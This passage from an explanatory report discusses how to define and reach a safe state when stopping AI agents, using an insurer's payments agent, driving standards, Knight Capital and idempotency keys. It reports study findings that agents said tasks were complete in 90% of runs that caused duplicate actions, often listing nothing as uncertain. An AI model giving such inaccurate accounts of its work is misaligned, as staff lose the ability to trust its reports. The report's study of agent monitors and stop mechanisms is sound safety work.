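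In a second simulation, a shopping agent had to keep a cart under a $50 budget and could remove at most five items before checkout. If the agent froze, an expensive cart would reach checkout unchanged. The guardrail kept the total under budget for seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model without the special training, did equally well, but eight carts are too few to say much about either.

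The fallback policy was also less dependable than its monitor predicted. In the driving task, the monitor correctly flagged only 56% of the actions after which the fallback would fail. A payments agent with the same weakness would send doubtful instructions because its monitor wrongly predicted that it could recall them. Pandya and colleagues trained the guardrail in simulators that reported whether each run had ended in failure, and they say that such simulators are not available for many kinds of agent. They also defined failure separately for each task, as a collision or leaving the road for the car and as a total above budget for the cart.

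### Treating harm as permanent

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, treat harm as an absorbing state because nobody can "unleak data or unsend an email". They recorded 357 runs of an agent on 40 simulated office tasks. At each step they noted how sensitive the data it had seen was, how powerful a tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible, and combined these into five levels from "safe" to "violated". In their model, an agent's exposure to data and tools could only increase, so the calculated chance of an eventual violation was 100% from every state. They attribute this to how they built the model. The result still shows why a definition based on permanent harm needs a time limit, since almost any state will look unsafe over an unlimited period.

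The risk of a violation within five steps depended heavily on the kind of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the "elevated" level had a 96.9% chance of reaching one. In system administration and code debugging, the chance was below 5% from any state. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that a single universal monitor is "suboptimal", and they built a monitor with separate probabilities for each category of task. On 72 test runs, it caught 36 of 38 violations and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs.

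The real gap between the categories may be smaller, because the scoring did not cover the contents of emails and could count a message as a leak even if the agent had removed the private details first. One set of levels and one formula still worked for all four kinds of work, though each kind needed its own probabilities.

Whether harm is permanent also depends on the kind of work. If the insurer listed "wrong row in the database" as an absorbing state, the claims agent would be in permanent violation soon after starting, even though a clerk can correct the row in a minute.

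### Reversibility as a universal test

One definition could still cover every domain if someone found a general test for harm. Reversibility is an obvious candidate. Under that test, a state is safe if someone can undo everything the agent has done. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a full record of that state, whoever restores it must need no one else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The claims rows meet all three conditions as long as no outsider has seen or acted on them. A payment instruction fails the second because the insurer needs the bank's help, and it fails the third once the supplier has the money.

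The test gives the right verdict on both agents at the moment they stop, but it works less well for correct payments, which are as hard to reverse as wrong ones. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with an agent that has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict ban on irreversible actions would stop the agent from making the omelette, and would also stop an insurer from ever paying a claim.

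People also disagree about what is reversible. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, treat a sent email as something the sender can make up for with a correction, and a settled financial transaction as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi put any message meant for outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete it. Either view of an email can be right, depending on what it said and who has read it. When Sufi rated 148 agent tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched those already in Waghmare and Sufi's own registry. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

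Undoing an action can also do harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the saved copy erased a colleague's later edits in all eight cases where there were any. An insurer that rolled back its claims database could likewise lose a clerk's corrections. Waghmare and Sufi do not offer reversibility as a substitute for judging severity or for domain-specific limits.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a reversibility rule as a gate in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The gate refused any change to records unless it could find a sufficiently reliable way to undo it, using a catalogue of actions and remedies written by hand for each domain. With the same threshold, task scores improved for four of six models on the airline work but for only one of six on the retail work. The scores measure how well the agent did the job, not how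 much harm the gate prevented, so they do not show that the gate was a mistake in retail. They do suggest that the same rule can hinder an agent's work much more in one business than in another.

### Doing nothing as a universal test

Another general test compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues explored several versions while looking for a way to penalise unwanted side effects in any task. They first penalised changes from the starting state, but in a simulated sushi restaurant this led agents to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible. Comparing with doing nothing removed that problem, but an agent that had earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then put the vase back to be smashed, because it would have been smashed without the agent.

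The version Krakovna and colleagues prefer compares each action with doing nothing at that step alone, which avoided both faults. It still gives poor answers when doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any point leads to a crash, so the comparison would not penalise it for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they admit that this is "challenging to define in a task-independent way".

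In *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), blocking an action is always safe, but only because of how the paper defines safety. A rule is a safety rule if every violation of it happens at a definite point in the record of actions. Blocking adds nothing to that record, so it cannot break such a rule. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a different kind of rule, because a missing confirmation might still arrive later. Ray proves that no gate acting before each action can enforce it. The gate cannot reverse a payment once it has gone, and blocking it would also prevent payments that would have been confirmed.

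The insurer's duty to find out what happened to its three unanswered payments is a rule of this kind. A deadline would make a breach easy to detect, but a gate that can only block actions still couldn't make anyone ring the bank. The payments agent's equivalent of following the road is to keep reading the bank's replies and to ask about any that don't arrive.

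## The view that each kind of work needs its own safe state

People who hold a third view agree that a safe state is always a condition free of unreasonable risk, but they expect that condition to differ between claim forms, payments, cars and hospital records. They therefore want people who know each kind of work to write down its safe state beforehand. For example, only someone who knows how banks answer would think of "keep reading the bank's replies" as the safe course for a payments agent.

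### From unreasonable risk to separate conditions

Engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so they can't estimate it until someone has decided what counts as harm. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, counts only physical injury and damage to health. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that this leaves out damage to property and reputation. That definition is sensible for brakes, but if the insurer adopted it, both of its agents would nearly always count as safe, because paying a supplier twice doesn't injure anyone.

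Risk also depends on who bears the harm. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, gives the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance. Mistakes by the insurer's agents also harm different people. If the claims agent reads £7,100 as £1,100, a customer loses £6,000 and may never learn why. If the payments agent pays a supplier twice, the insurer bears the loss, and its accounts staff have good reason to look for it.

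The time available to reach a safe state also differs. A car that loses its cameras on a motorway may hit something within seconds, whereas leaving a folder of claim forms unread does little harm for days.

If the harms, the people and the timing all differ between kinds of work, the safe state probably differs too. This inference still needs evidence, because a single state, such as being switched off, might carry little risk in every kind of work.

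The report on the February 2025 workshop at the University of Pennsylvania concludes that "there does not exist one concise definition" of safety. Some of the definitions participants discussed concern states that a system must avoid, such as a drone hitting the ceiling. Others concern resistance to attackers, and still others concern the people affected, who may see a system as unsafe even when it meets every technical requirement. Participants did agree that harm depends on context, so the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one setting and a catastrophe in another.

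Their agreement carries some weight because many of them came from control theory and formal methods, the fields with the most to gain from a single formal definition, but it came out of one day's discussion. They also listed the design of a formal language for context-dependent requirements as an open research problem, so they had not given up on a common notation.

### One industry, several definitions

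Road vehicles are a harder test of the argument, because carmakers build similar products and follow the same international standards. Stolte and colleagues compared those standards as they stood in 2021 and found their definitions of a safe state inconsistent.

ISO 26262 defines a safe state as an operating mode, after a failure, that carries no unreasonable risk. This can include degraded operation, so a car can be in a safe state while still moving. A draft of ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by a system's limitations rather than by faults, equated the safe state with the "minimal risk condition", a state meant to reduce risk when a car cannot complete its trip. ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, distinguished the two. On Stolte and colleagues' reading of it, the minimal risk condition is whatever state the car's safety mechanisms bring it to, and the remaining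 risk may still be too high to count as safe. For example, a car might pull on to a narrow verge at night, as designed, and still be at risk of being hit by a lorry.

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition", according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026). A faulty car driving slowly to a garage could therefore be in a safe state under ISO 26262 without having reached a minimal risk condition under J3016. The documents also differ on who brings the car to the minimal risk condition. Under J3016 it is a user or the driving system, under ISO/TR 4804 it is the system, and ISO 21448 does not specify. The insurer's instructions would have the same gap if they required the payments to "reach a safe state" without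 specifying whether the agent, the surrounding program or an accounts clerk had to take them there.

Stolte and colleagues define a safe state broadly, as a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". This definition would fit an insurer as well as a carmaker, so it gives neither much guidance. They therefore add terms for how a system behaves after a particular combination of faults, f. A score, o(f), is 1 if the system is safe and still does its job, 0 if it is safe but has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. When the score is 1, they also compare the system's remaining performance with that of a fault-free system. The examples below apply these terms to the payments agent.

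| Term | What the system does after the fault | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Does its job at the normal standard and stays safe | One of two connections to the bank fails, and the program uses the other |
| Fail-degraded | Does its job below the normal standard and stays safe | The address service is down, so the agent pays without filling in addresses |
| Fail-safe | Stops doing its job and settles in a defined, safe condition | The invoice database fails before the batch begins, and the agent sends nothing |
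| Fail-unsafe | Cannot keep to a safe state | The bank stops answering, and the agent sends the same instructions again without an idempotency key |

The same agent appears under all four terms because each term describes a response to particular faults. Stolte and colleagues warn that even one uncovered combination invalidates a label for the whole system.

They also show why it is a mistake to judge a stopped part by itself. In their example, two electric motors steer a car. When one motor develops a fault, it goes slack and applies no force. That motor is fail-safe, but the car's safety depends on whether the other motor can steer without it. Similarly, when an agent stops, whether the payments are safe depends on what the surrounding program, the accounts staff and the bank do next.

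### When stopping is the hazard

After the same failure, one machine may be able to switch off safely while another has to keep running. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the German research organisation Fraunhofer's catalogue for assessing AI applications, compares two machines whose software can no longer recognise their surroundings. A robot vacuum cleaner reaches a safe state by switching off, but a moving driverless vehicle might need to slow down gradually and send warning signals.

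They recommend keeping basic functions going while a fault is brief and the risk manageable. For example, the vehicle's software could briefly estimate its surroundings from data it had just collected. If the fault lasts or the risk becomes uncontrollable, the application should move to a condition that is safe but may do nothing useful, such as handing control to a human driver. The firm has to decide in advance when to switch from the first response to the second.

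Brettin and colleagues describe a case in which neither the machine nor a person can take over. A driverless car meets roadworks that its software cannot handle, so a remote operator steers it through by radio link. If the link fails halfway, the operator has no control and the software is in conditions it was not designed for. Braking hard in a straight line could also be unsafe, under the assumptions of an earlier study by some of the same researchers. They simulated a remotely driven car doing this on an urban road with another vehicle behind it, for various braking strengths and reaction times.

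They propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated system in the car could still bring it to an acceptable stop without the remote link. Similarly, the insurer could let the payments agent send an instruction only if staff could find out what had happened to that instruction without the agent's help. The insurer would then consider the safe state before each payment instead of after an alert.

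Reduced service is sometimes the safe state itself, as well as a way to limit the inconvenience of a stop. Several recent designs apply this idea to AI agents by withdrawing an agent's powers a few at a time. Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, propose restricting an agent that behaves unsafely to read-only or search-only work. In their hospital example, an agent helping a doctor tries to open the records of patients who are not under that doctor's care. It then loses the ability to make new queries or change data, but it can still summarise the charts it is allowed to see while the hospital blocks the route it used and investigates. The paper includes a plan for testing the design but reports no results.

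In a hospital, an agent can do harm just by reading the wrong record, which is presumably why Khan and colleagues also block new queries. For the insurer's payments, by contrast, read-only access to the bank is close to ideal, because it is enough to ask about the three unanswered instructions.

*SafeHarness* (2026) withdraws an agent's tools in five levels. At level 0 the agent can use all its tools. Level 1 removes destructive tools, level 2 removes network tools, level 3 removes tools that execute commands, and at level 4 the agent can only read. This order suits the claims agent, which works on the insurer's own machines, but it could go wrong for payments. If the payments agent reaches the bank through a network tool, level 2 stops it from asking about the missing payments while it can still run commands on the insurer's machines. An order designed for payments would remove the ability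 to send money first and the ability to ask the bank last.

*JW-ASTClaw* (2026), a system of AI agents for running a solar telescope, responds to failures by switching to a series of fallbacks instead of reducing the agents' permissions. If the network fails and the agents cannot reach the remote language model, they produce plain data summaries, and the system is designed to make its decisions with a smaller on-site model, which still needs testing on the station's own hardware. If that model fails too, the telescope's older rule-based software takes over. As a last resort, a person makes the observations by hand. The safe state at a telescope includes continuing to observe the Sun, since nobody can go back and record what it missed.

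### What a trading stop leaves behind

In finance, too, halting a program can leave the danger in place. A trading firm's program sends an exchange orders, or offers to buy or sell shares. Until somebody accepts an order, the firm can usually withdraw it. Once the order has gone through, the firm has a position, meaning that it either owns shares whose price may fall or has sold shares that it must later buy back at a price that may rise. Stopping the program and withdrawing its orders does not close the positions the firm already has.

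On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The trades were in 154 stocks and involved more than 397 million shares. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using years earlier. When customers' orders reached it, the old code began sending orders to the market without registering that earlier ones had already gone through.

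By the time Knight stopped sending orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 of the stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these unwanted positions, or about 7% of their combined size. Without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

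Knight's case shows that, to be in a safe state, a trading firm has to have no open orders and positions small enough that it could survive a bad day. Only more trading can reduce a position, so a rule that halted everything would have kept Knight in danger. Selling too quickly would also have been risky, since Knight's own trading had contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the stocks within those 45 minutes.

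The market access rule, already in force, required brokers to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that looked like duplicates (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Knight held its unexplained trades in an account with a $2 million limit, but it had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The tool that displayed the firm's positions needed a person to watch it, did not show the limits, and ran late when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for stopping the program when it malfunctioned and no instructions for staff on handling a serious incident.

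European rules address stopping more directly. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately. They must also set limits on orders and positions before using an algorithm, and include the cancellation function in an annual stress test. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Kill functionality* (2017), which answers firms' questions, adds that one decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset, and recommends gradual procedures so that the withdrawal does not disrupt the market.

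The cancellation requirement covers only unexecuted orders. Other parts of the regulation deal with positions, through limits set beforehand and checks on market risk after trades are executed. A firm that met the cancellation requirement would still have to decide for itself what to do with the positions it had already acquired, as Knight did after 45 minutes.

### Sectors and workflows

Assigning one safe state to each sector is difficult because work within a sector can differ in how easily mistakes are undone. Trading and paying suppliers both belong to finance, but a trader can sell unwanted shares, at some cost, while an insurer has no similar way to recover a payment to a fraudster.

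*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, by Na Young Ahn, proposes that an AI system's safe state should depend on its field. A monitor separate from the AI would check each proposed action against a signed policy, and a gate would allow, hold or refuse it. After a serious violation, the system would move to its safe state. In driving, medical devices and industrial control, this would be a tested substitute controller or a restricted mode, because cutting the power could endanger life. In finance, administration and document automation, it would involve measures such as cancelling the transaction, withdrawing the AI's access, waiting for approval or isolating data.

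Ahn describes a design but reports no working system, experimental data or measured response time, and labels the sample policies as not field-tested.

The grouping of finance with document automation also needs revision, because it is reasonable only for actions that the gate catches before they leave the company. After that, the insurer can isolate the claims agent's 312 rows, but it cannot count on cancelling three payments that the bank may already have processed. Ahn accepts this limit and relies on the gate to block risky actions beforehand.

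Other authors assign different safe states to the same kinds of system. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a proposed architecture for running AI agents, write that a customer-support assistant might give limited answers when something fails, while a safety-critical controller might halt. Ahn lists industrial controllers among the systems that should not simply lose power. Both could be right, since some industrial controllers run factory presses, which are likely to be harmless when they stop, and others run chemical reactors, which are not.

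It is better to divide the work by the properties of the task. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* considers how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how much freedom the agent has. It lists financial transactions as irreversible and summarising text as low-stakes, which fits the usual intuition about the insurer's two agents. But it also lists access to personal and financial data as high-stakes, and overwriting data as irreversible. The claims agent routinely handles personal and financial data, and if it replaced existing database rows instead of adding new ones, those changes would be irreversible, like the payments agent's transactions.

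### What a written definition must contain

Poretschkin and colleagues are more specific than most about what a firm should record. For a move to a safe state, they ask for the conditions that trigger it, the longest acceptable delay, a description of the state, how reliably the system reaches it, and the most damage the firm can justify accepting during the move. For reduced service, they also ask which functions will continue, how long they must stay reliable, and when the system must stop. Ahn's policy record adds the person who approves and a way to appeal.

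Together, these suggest six entries for any workflow. The answers below are invented and cover a driverless car that loses its cameras and a trading program like Knight's.

| Entry | Driverless car | Trading program |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to prevent | Injury to passengers and other road users | Losses the firm could not survive; distorted prices for other investors |
| Condition to reach | Stationary, clear of traffic, warning lights on | No open orders; every position known and below its limit |
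| How long it stays safe | Until the lights run down or the passengers need to leave | Until the market next opens, when a trader must review what remains |
| Triggers | Camera signal missing or implausible | More shares leaving the program than customers ordered; a position above its limit |
| Time allowed | Seconds to start slowing; a minute or two to stop | Seconds to withdraw orders; hours to reduce positions |
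| Who can restart | A technician, after testing the cameras | Someone whom senior management has named, after finding the cause |

The losses come first because the other entries depend on them. If Knight had listed only its own losses, it could have ignored the investors who got worse prices that morning because of its trades. The entry should also set how much the firm will accept losing during the stop, because a trader who reduces a position slowly bears the risk for longer, just as a car that brakes gently travels further before it stops.

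A trigger needs a way to cause the stop. Before the market opened on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the retired code. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. A better trigger would have compared the shares leaving the program with the shares customers had ordered, and blocked further orders on a mismatch without anyone having to open an email.

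The time allowed should be a testable number. Khan and colleagues give the example of a hospital that requires the system to halt any unauthorised attempt to open patient records within 200 milliseconds, with at least 99.9% reliability. The trading program in the table needs two time limits, since withdrawing orders and reducing positions take very different amounts of time.

Existing designs differ most in their rules for restarting. The solar telescope returns to full operation after one successful call to its language model, which is fine when the fault was a lost connection. *SafeHarness* restores one level of permissions after a set number of harmless steps, five in its example, so an agent that had been reduced to read-only work could regain all its permissions in 20 such steps, even though a fraudster's planted instruction might still be in its files. Ahn requires approval from a separate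 person, after someone has found the cause and checked the correction. That seems about right for a program that spends other people's money, though it would be excessive for a telescope with an unreliable network.

### Fragmented practice and convenient definitions

A company with 60 AI workflows would have to write, test and update 60 definitions of a safe state, and its staff might learn one set of habits in the claims office and another in accounts. An auditor would struggle to compare the definitions. There is also evidence that loose language causes confusion. In the publications that Stolte and colleagues reviewed, some engineers used "fail-operational" for a system that keeps working just long enough to reach a safe stop, others used it for one that carries on as normal, and one publication used it for a system that merely avoids creating danger.

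They solved this by agreeing on the terms and then applying them separately to each system. The Fraunhofer catalogue similarly has one set of headings that each firm fills in for its own application. The night-shift analyst could still always disable the agent's login first, then check the workflow's own page for the next step. This reduces the confusion more than the effort. An out-of-date definition can also do harm, for instance if accounts staff rely on a bank cut-off time that has changed. It would make sense for the company to write full definitions for work that affects outsiders and to use a shared default, such as discarding unfinished output and starting again, for the rest.

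The more serious objection is that a firm writing its own definition can make it too easy to meet. The insurer could define the safe state for payments as "the agent's access is revoked", and would then reach it by one minute past ten every time. Brokers have had similar freedom in setting order limits. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of findings from the body that supervises American brokers, reports that some firms set limits that were unreasonable for their business, and that some could not document why their limits were reasonable.

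Documentation and certification do not prevent this. The market access rule already required brokers to keep a written description of their controls and the chief executive to certify those controls every year. The SEC found Knight's description inadequate and its 2012 certification defective, but only after the loss.

A firm can check a draft definition of a safe state against incident records of the kind Ahn proposes and regulators' tolerances for disruption. It can also run its own test by asking whether an agent could stop without the definition being met. If not, the definition requires nothing beyond stopping the agent. "The agent's access is revoked" fails this test, but "The bank has accounted for every instruction" passes, because it would have been false at one minute past ten, when three answers were missing.

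## What becomes of actions already under way

A rule that the bank must account for every instruction helps only if somebody can find out what happened to each one. For some actions, nobody on the sender's side can find out, perhaps for hours, and until then they can only guess whether stopping is safe.

### What a missing reply can mean

One of the insurer's three unanswered payments is £4,200 for a roofing firm. The program around the agent sent the instruction to the bank and gave up after 30 seconds without an answer (a timeout). The instruction may never have reached the bank. The bank may have paid the firm, but its reply may have been lost. Or the instruction may still be in a queue, in which case the bank will pay the firm later. The insurer's log shows the same timeout whichever of these happened.

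*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a Microsoft study of how AI agents deal with this problem, lists five states that a requested action may be in. It is absent if it never happened, committed if it took effect, and late if it will take effect after the sender has stopped waiting. It is partial if only some of a batch went through, and duplicated if the network delivered the request twice and the receiver carried out both copies. Duplication can be the hardest to notice, because the sender gets an ordinary success message.

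An error message is little better than silence as evidence of whether a payment was made. A server may make the payment and then fail while writing its reply, so the sender receives an error for a payment that went through.

### Why checking first cannot always work

Checking the bank's records and resending a payment only if it isn't there will not always work, unless the receiver can recognise repeats or the sender knows how long a request can stay in transit. Li proves that this limitation applies to every rule based only on what the sender can observe.

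Suppose the bank treats every instruction as a new payment. If the original instruction was lost, the insurer can pay the roofing firm only by sending another, so any rule that guarantees payment must require the insurer to resend at some point, say by half past ten. Now suppose the instruction was not lost, and the bank will act on it at eleven. Until then, the insurer sees exactly what it would see if the instruction had been lost, so it resends by half past ten and the firm is paid twice, receiving £8,400 in total. A rule against resending avoids the duplicate but leaves the firm unpaid whenever the instruction was lost.

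Suppose the rule is certain to finish the job within time T after a lost request, and a completed action appears in the receiver's records after a lag λ. If the original request takes effect more than T + λ after the timeout, the rule is certain to cause a duplicate. This holds however capable the agent is, because the proof assumes nothing about how the rule makes its decisions.

The sender can avoid this problem if it knows the longest time, Δ, that a request can spend in transit. It then waits Δ + λ, checks the records and safely resends the request if the payment is missing. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

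The proof concerns a sender that must get the payment made. Staff who have just stopped a workflow are in a slightly better position, because they can leave the roofing firm unpaid for a day while they find out whether the payment went through. An agent told to finish the batch is under more pressure to guess.

### How AI agents behaved

Li built simulated services, including billing, email, a ticket system and a database, and had agents use them for office tasks such as billing customers for an invoice. The simulation injected faults at chosen moments and kept a ledger, hidden from the agents, of every action that took effect. The study covered 25,930 runs, nine models and four surrounding programs, three of which were products in real use.

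When an action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. Two weaker models did so in 18%. The six strongest models caused a duplicate in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network had delivered the request twice.

All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late request still ended up with a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using records that lagged behind events and had waited out the published lag, but they counted it from the error, and the request took effect after the error. In 84 other runs with late requests, the agent never resent, and the action was done exactly once in 99% of them.

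Agents also had a lower duplicate rate on services with no records to check (13%) than on services with up-to-date records (28%). Without records they usually asked a human operator, while with records they trusted a search that could not show a request still in transit. However, the comparison makes asking a human look more effective than it would be in practice, because the simulated operator could see what had actually happened and answered honestly after 15 simulated minutes. An accounts clerk at the insurer would, like the agent, have no response from the bank.

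Li then made one change to the services, so that every action that could cause a duplicate accepted idempotency keys. Originally, only billing and one social network did. The results below combine four models.

| What really happened | What the agent saw | Duplicates, keys on few services | Duplicates, keys on every service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action took effect and the reply was lost | Timeout | 9% | 4% |
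| The action took effect and the server then reported a failure | Error | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch took effect | Timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The action took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 7% |

Li also estimated that, for faults that a check of the records could resolve, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates. For late and doubled requests, the rules of the receiving service accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. The surrounding program made almost no difference in either case. A better model therefore mainly protects an insurer against lost replies, while protection against late and doubled requests depends mostly on its bank's rules.

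Some added safeguards made results worse. Software that silently retried failed requests cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. In another case, the agent was told that a safeguard would check the records before any retry. With this safeguard in place, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asked for human help less often, and its duplicate rate on late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

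These tests show what agents do when a request is late, but not how often banks are late. Every instruction also ended with a sentence asking the agent to do each thing exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates on late requests rose from 58% to 71%. The finding that matters most after a stop may be that the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs that produced a duplicate, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. Staff at the insurer should not treat the payments agent's last message as evidence of what the bank did.

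### Sending again with the same key

An idempotency key lets the insurer resend an instruction without risking a second payment. The program attaches this key, a unique label, to the £4,200 instruction before first sending it and reuses it on every later attempt. If the first instruction got lost, the bank pays when the second arrives. If the bank has already paid, it returns the original result. If the first is still in a queue, the bank pays on whichever copy arrives first, and the other has no effect. Li proves that resending with the same key until an answer comes back is correct in all five states.

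The bank must store the key sent with each payment request, carry out the payment at most once, and return the original response to any repeat. It must also keep each key for longer than a copy of the request can stay in transit, or it will treat a very late copy as a new payment.

The sender's part is easy to get wrong. In Li's tests, none of the 432 late requests that agents resent with the original key produced a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the agent had sent the first attempt without a key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both ended in a duplicate. Software outside the model should therefore create the key and save it where a stop cannot destroy it.

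An agent with limited permissions still needs the key. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,152 high-risk agent actions with uncertain results, and in 39.8% of them the agent proposed the same action again. Single-use tokens did not prevent the repeats, because the system issued a new token for each proposal. In one example, a user approves a single $500 transfer, the confirmation goes missing, and a second token allows a second transfer. Xu and colleagues instead tie the permission to the user's original approval, so that a repeated request leads to the same record and the same key.

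An idempotency key guarantees that a payment happens once, but after a security alert the insurer may not want it to happen at all. If staff suspect that the roofing invoice is a forgery, they want to find out whether the bank has paid it without triggering the payment. Resending the request with the same key would trigger it if the bank had not already paid, so they may still need to look the payment up.

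### Looking up the result

A look-up is safe to repeat because it changes nothing. It works only if the bank lets the insurer search for an instruction, preferably by the insurer's own reference, and lists instructions it has received but not yet processed. The insurer also needs to have kept its read-only access to the bank when it stopped the agent.

A look-up that finds the £4,200 confirms the payment, but one that finds nothing may not rule it out. The instruction may be in a queue that the bank's records do not cover, or the records may be out of date. Li studied runs in which a reply went missing and the agent checked records before resending. Agents caused duplicates in 0.8% of these runs when the records were up to date and in 13.4% when the records lagged. If a clerk finds nothing at 10:05 and pays the firm by hand, the firm may be paid twice.

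### Holding the payment until reconciliation

The clerk can instead mark the payment's status as unknown and not resend it before reconciliation, when the insurer compares its records with the bank's. For this to work, the bank must eventually produce a record that is complete up to a stated time, such as a statement for a closed day, and must not act on the instruction after that time without saying so.

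Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes software for running agents that saves a record of each action before sending it. If the system crashes before a confirmed result comes back, the action stays "unknown" after the restart. The software neither resends the action nor treats the missing reply as evidence that it didn't happen. It requests a receipt from the outside service if the service supports this, and otherwise it can flag the action for a person's attention.

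Holding takes time, and how much depends on the longest possible delay. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 60 seconds before checking got everything done exactly once in 43% of runs, and waiting two minutes did so in 99%. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Keys on every service, with software that attached them, succeeded in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half. People can wait longer than an agent in the middle of a task, so a roofing firm that expects its money within 30 days loses nothing if the insurer holds the payment overnight.

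The insurer's records have to show when a payment's outcome is uncertain. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that notes "order placed" in its memory before the database has confirmed the order. If the order then fails, the agent carries on as though it existed. The paper's design changes the agent's memory only when a receipt arrives. Recording "payment failed" after a timeout would be just as wrong, and probably more expensive, since somebody would then pay again.

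### Compensating for what went through

When an action has taken effect and turns out to be unwanted, the insurer can only offset it with a compensating action. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out a systematic way to do this in databases, which they called a saga. A saga breaks a long job into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs each step with another that offsets it. If a later step fails, the program runs the offsetting steps in reverse order.

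Suppose the insurer is helping a family whose house has flooded. The program books a hotel, hires a car and then fails to find a builder, so it cancels the car and then the hotel. Cancelling does not undo everything, because the hotel may keep a fee and another guest may have lost the room. An immediate stop in the middle of a saga can also do harm by halting the program before it cancels the car. A controlled stop would let the cancellations finish.

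Compensation depends on the receiving side more than the other remedies do. The hotel has to offer cancellation, and the roofing firm has to return any money it should not have received. Compensation also requires knowing what happened. If the insurer asks the firm to return a second £4,200 that the bank never sent, it creates a new dispute. In practice, compensation comes after a look-up or reconciliation, and it never removes the original mistake. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

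Here is the roofing payment under each remedy, in the three cases that produce the same timeout.

| Remedy | What the bank must offer | Instruction got lost | Paid, reply lost | Still in a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with the same key | Stores keys and carries out each once | Firm paid once | Bank returns the original result | Firm paid once, by whichever copy arrives first |
| Look up, then resend if missing | Searchable, up-to-date records | Firm paid once | Clerk finds the payment and stops | Clerk finds nothing, resends, and the firm gets £8,400 |
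| Hold until reconciliation | A record complete up to a stated time | Firm paid late, but once | Clerk marks it paid | Payment appears in a later record; firm paid once |
| Compensate | A way to get money back, and usually the firm's consent | Nothing to offset | Nothing to offset, unless the invoice was false | Clerk reclaims £4,200 if somebody has already paid twice |

The insurer can combine holding, looking up and resending a payment. Holding is a sensible default for the first hour because it needs nothing from the bank straight away, and a look-up during that hour may settle early whether the payment went through. If the bank accepts idempotency keys, staff can resend once they are sure they want the payment made. The claims agent rarely needs any of these steps.

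### What stop functions do to calls already sent

Most software frameworks for building agents now have a stop function, and their documentation shows that it acts mainly on the agent's next step.

Strands Agents' *typescript v1.0.0 rc.3* (2026), the release notes for an open-source toolkit, explains that the program checks for a stop between pieces of model output and before each tool call. It never forcibly interrupts a running tool. If an operator presses stop just after the program has sent the £4,200 instruction, the program waits for the bank's answer and then halts. This controlled stop is usually the right behaviour for payments.

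A developer can easily make a stop interrupt a tool's network request by using sample code in the release notes that passes the stop signal to the request. This saves time when the tool is downloading a web page, but with a payment tool, the bank may already have received the instruction when the connection closes, so the stop itself makes the outcome unknown.

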